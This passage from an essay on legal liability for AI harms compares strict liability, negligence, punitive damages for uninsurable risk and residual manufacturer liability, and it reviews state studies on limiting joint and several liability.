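Even the richest developer is judgment-proof for the largest disasters, meaning it could not pay the full damages. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The table shows the cost of each programme plus the damages the developer expects to pay, which can never exceed its $5 billion.

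| Programme | Chance of disaster | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence, advanced programme required | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic ($10 million) | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced ($50 million) | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive ($200 million) | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

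Under strict liability, the developer adopts only the basic programme. If negligence law clearly requires the advanced programme, the developer adopts it, as Ramakrishnan argues. The comprehensive programme would be best for society, but a legal duty to adopt it would fail because the developer would rather keep the basic programme and risk its assets, at an expected cost of $60 million, than spend $200 million to comply. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability here but falls far short of solving the problem.

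In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of uninsurable disasters before they happen. If a model causes a smaller accident that its developer can pay for, and the same weakness could have led to a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that larger danger. Unlike ordinary punitive damages, these would not require malice or recklessness.

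Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing the $200 billion disaster. The developer could pay only $5 billion, so the expected unpaid harm is $19.5 million a year. If the same weakness also causes ten small accidents a year, punitive damages of $1.95 million per accident would cover that amount. The developer could then save money by repairing the weakness before any disaster happens.

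The method is hard to apply because it depends on the chance of disaster. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages should be $19.5 million per accident, but no jury could tell from a deleted database whether 1 in 1,000 is right. The method also fails if the most dangerous weaknesses don't cause small accidents first, and it gives developers another reason to hide small accidents.

Ramakrishnan suggests higher damages for developers that failed to look for harm or disclose it, and personal liability for directors whose company caused a catastrophe without having employed independent investigators. Courts can establish the facts these penalties depend on, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any liability rule is enough for harms on this scale. A developer already facing ruin after one disaster may take bigger risks, since only a large profit could save it. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators,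 or independent experts with legal powers, to check safety in advance.

### Two proposals for automated machines

Economists have made related proposals for self-driving cars and robots. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Shavell assumes that every car drives itself and the people inside are only passengers, so a rule about careless driving can't make the roads safer. He proposes that each side in a collision should be strictly liable for all the losses and pay the damages to the state. If two cars collide and cause $100,000 of harm, each side would pay $100,000, so each would have the full incentive to prevent the crash. This applies Holmström's unbalanced scheme to traffic. Because the damages go to the state, victims would have to rely on their own insurance.

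The proposal depends on the state learning about every serious crash. Self-driving cars record their trips and a wrecked car is hard to hide, but the firms involved could much more easily hide a deleted database and settle the matter among themselves.

In *Liability for Robots II* (2022), Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi assume that robot operators, and sometimes victims, can still prevent accidents by taking care. They propose "manufacturer residual liability", under which careless operators and victims bear the losses they cause, and the manufacturer pays when nobody was careless. In their model, this rule leads operators and victims to take proper care, and manufacturers invest in safer designs because they pay for the remaining accidents. The manufacturer's expected payments also raise the robot's price, which discourages people from overusing unsafe robots.

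Making the developer the residual payer would fill the gap in the variation of version A in which all three parties had been careful and the owner bore the whole loss. The developer would now pay the $1,000,000 and have a reason to look for flaws that nobody yet knows how to find. But in the original accident the developer knew about the flaw, and a purely residual rule would still let it off because the deployer and the operator were careless. The rule would need an exception for manufacturers at fault. The model also has only one manufacturer, whereas an AI agent usually has a developer and a deployer, and both would have to count as manufacturers.

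### What happened when states limited joint liability

Many American states have limited joint and several liability since the 1980s, which let economists test its effect on safety. In *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012) found that accidental death rates fell after states limited the rule, even though defendants as a group pay less under the limits. They interpret this as a sign that potential defendants took more care. In their theoretical model, limiting the rule can increase or decrease safety, depending on whether courts can observe care and on how the parties' actions combine to cause harm.

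Version A shows how reducing liability could increase safety. Suppose the deployer can pay its 50% share but is hard to sue. Under joint liability, the owner collects everything from the developer, which then recovers all of the operator's share but only half of the deployer's. The deployer expects to pay $2,500 a year, so it leaves out the $4,000 confirmation step. The developer expects to bear $4,500, which is still less than its own precaution would cost. Under several liability, the owner has to sue the deployer for its share. If the owner succeeds, the deployer expects to pay $5,000 and adds the step.

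Studies of childbirth and hospital care have reached similar results. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Iizuka of American hospital records from 1994 to 2007, which found fewer preventable complications after states limited joint liability. Doctors probably took more care because they could no longer count on a hospital to pay for their mistakes. Caps on punitive damages, by contrast, were associated with more complications. Currie and MacLeod had also found fewer complications of labour after reforms of joint liability, using birth records from 1989 to 2001. Making careless parties pay their own shares therefore seems to affect safety differently from reducing what they owe.

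In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, Rubin and Shepherd found no clear effect on deaths from limiting joint liability, though several other reforms that reduced liability were associated with fewer deaths. They suggest that liability can raise the price of products that save lives, such as medicines and safety equipment, and that potential victims may take more care when they expect less compensation. Ramakrishnan gives the example of vaccines, whose research and production recovered after Congress shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits.

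None of these studies perfectly isolates the effect of the rule, because states chose when to change their laws and often changed several at once. Other differences between states may therefore explain part of the results. The two studies of accidental deaths also conflict, which suggests that the estimates depend on choices about data and method.

The mechanism behind the favourable results could well apply to AI, where a poorer deployer often uses a rich developer's system. If deployers assume that victims will always sue the developer, joint liability may make deployers careless, as it seems to have done with some doctors. But doctors carry insurance and mostly stay in business long enough to be sued. A start-up that builds an agent may have neither the money nor the insurance to pay its share, and limiting joint liability would then leave victims with the loss without making the start-up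 more careful.

Decisions also differ in scale, because a hospital's rules affect its own patients, whereas one developer's choice can change the behaviour of agents at thousands of firms. A rule that weakened one developer's safety incentives could therefore cause more harm than better incentives for many deployers would prevent, and studies of doctors or household accidents could not reveal this. These studies also don't measure the effect of reputation, which may matter more than damages to a company whose customers can easily switch. Ramakrishnan cites research in which fear of bad publicity from lawsuits deterred companies more than the payments did.
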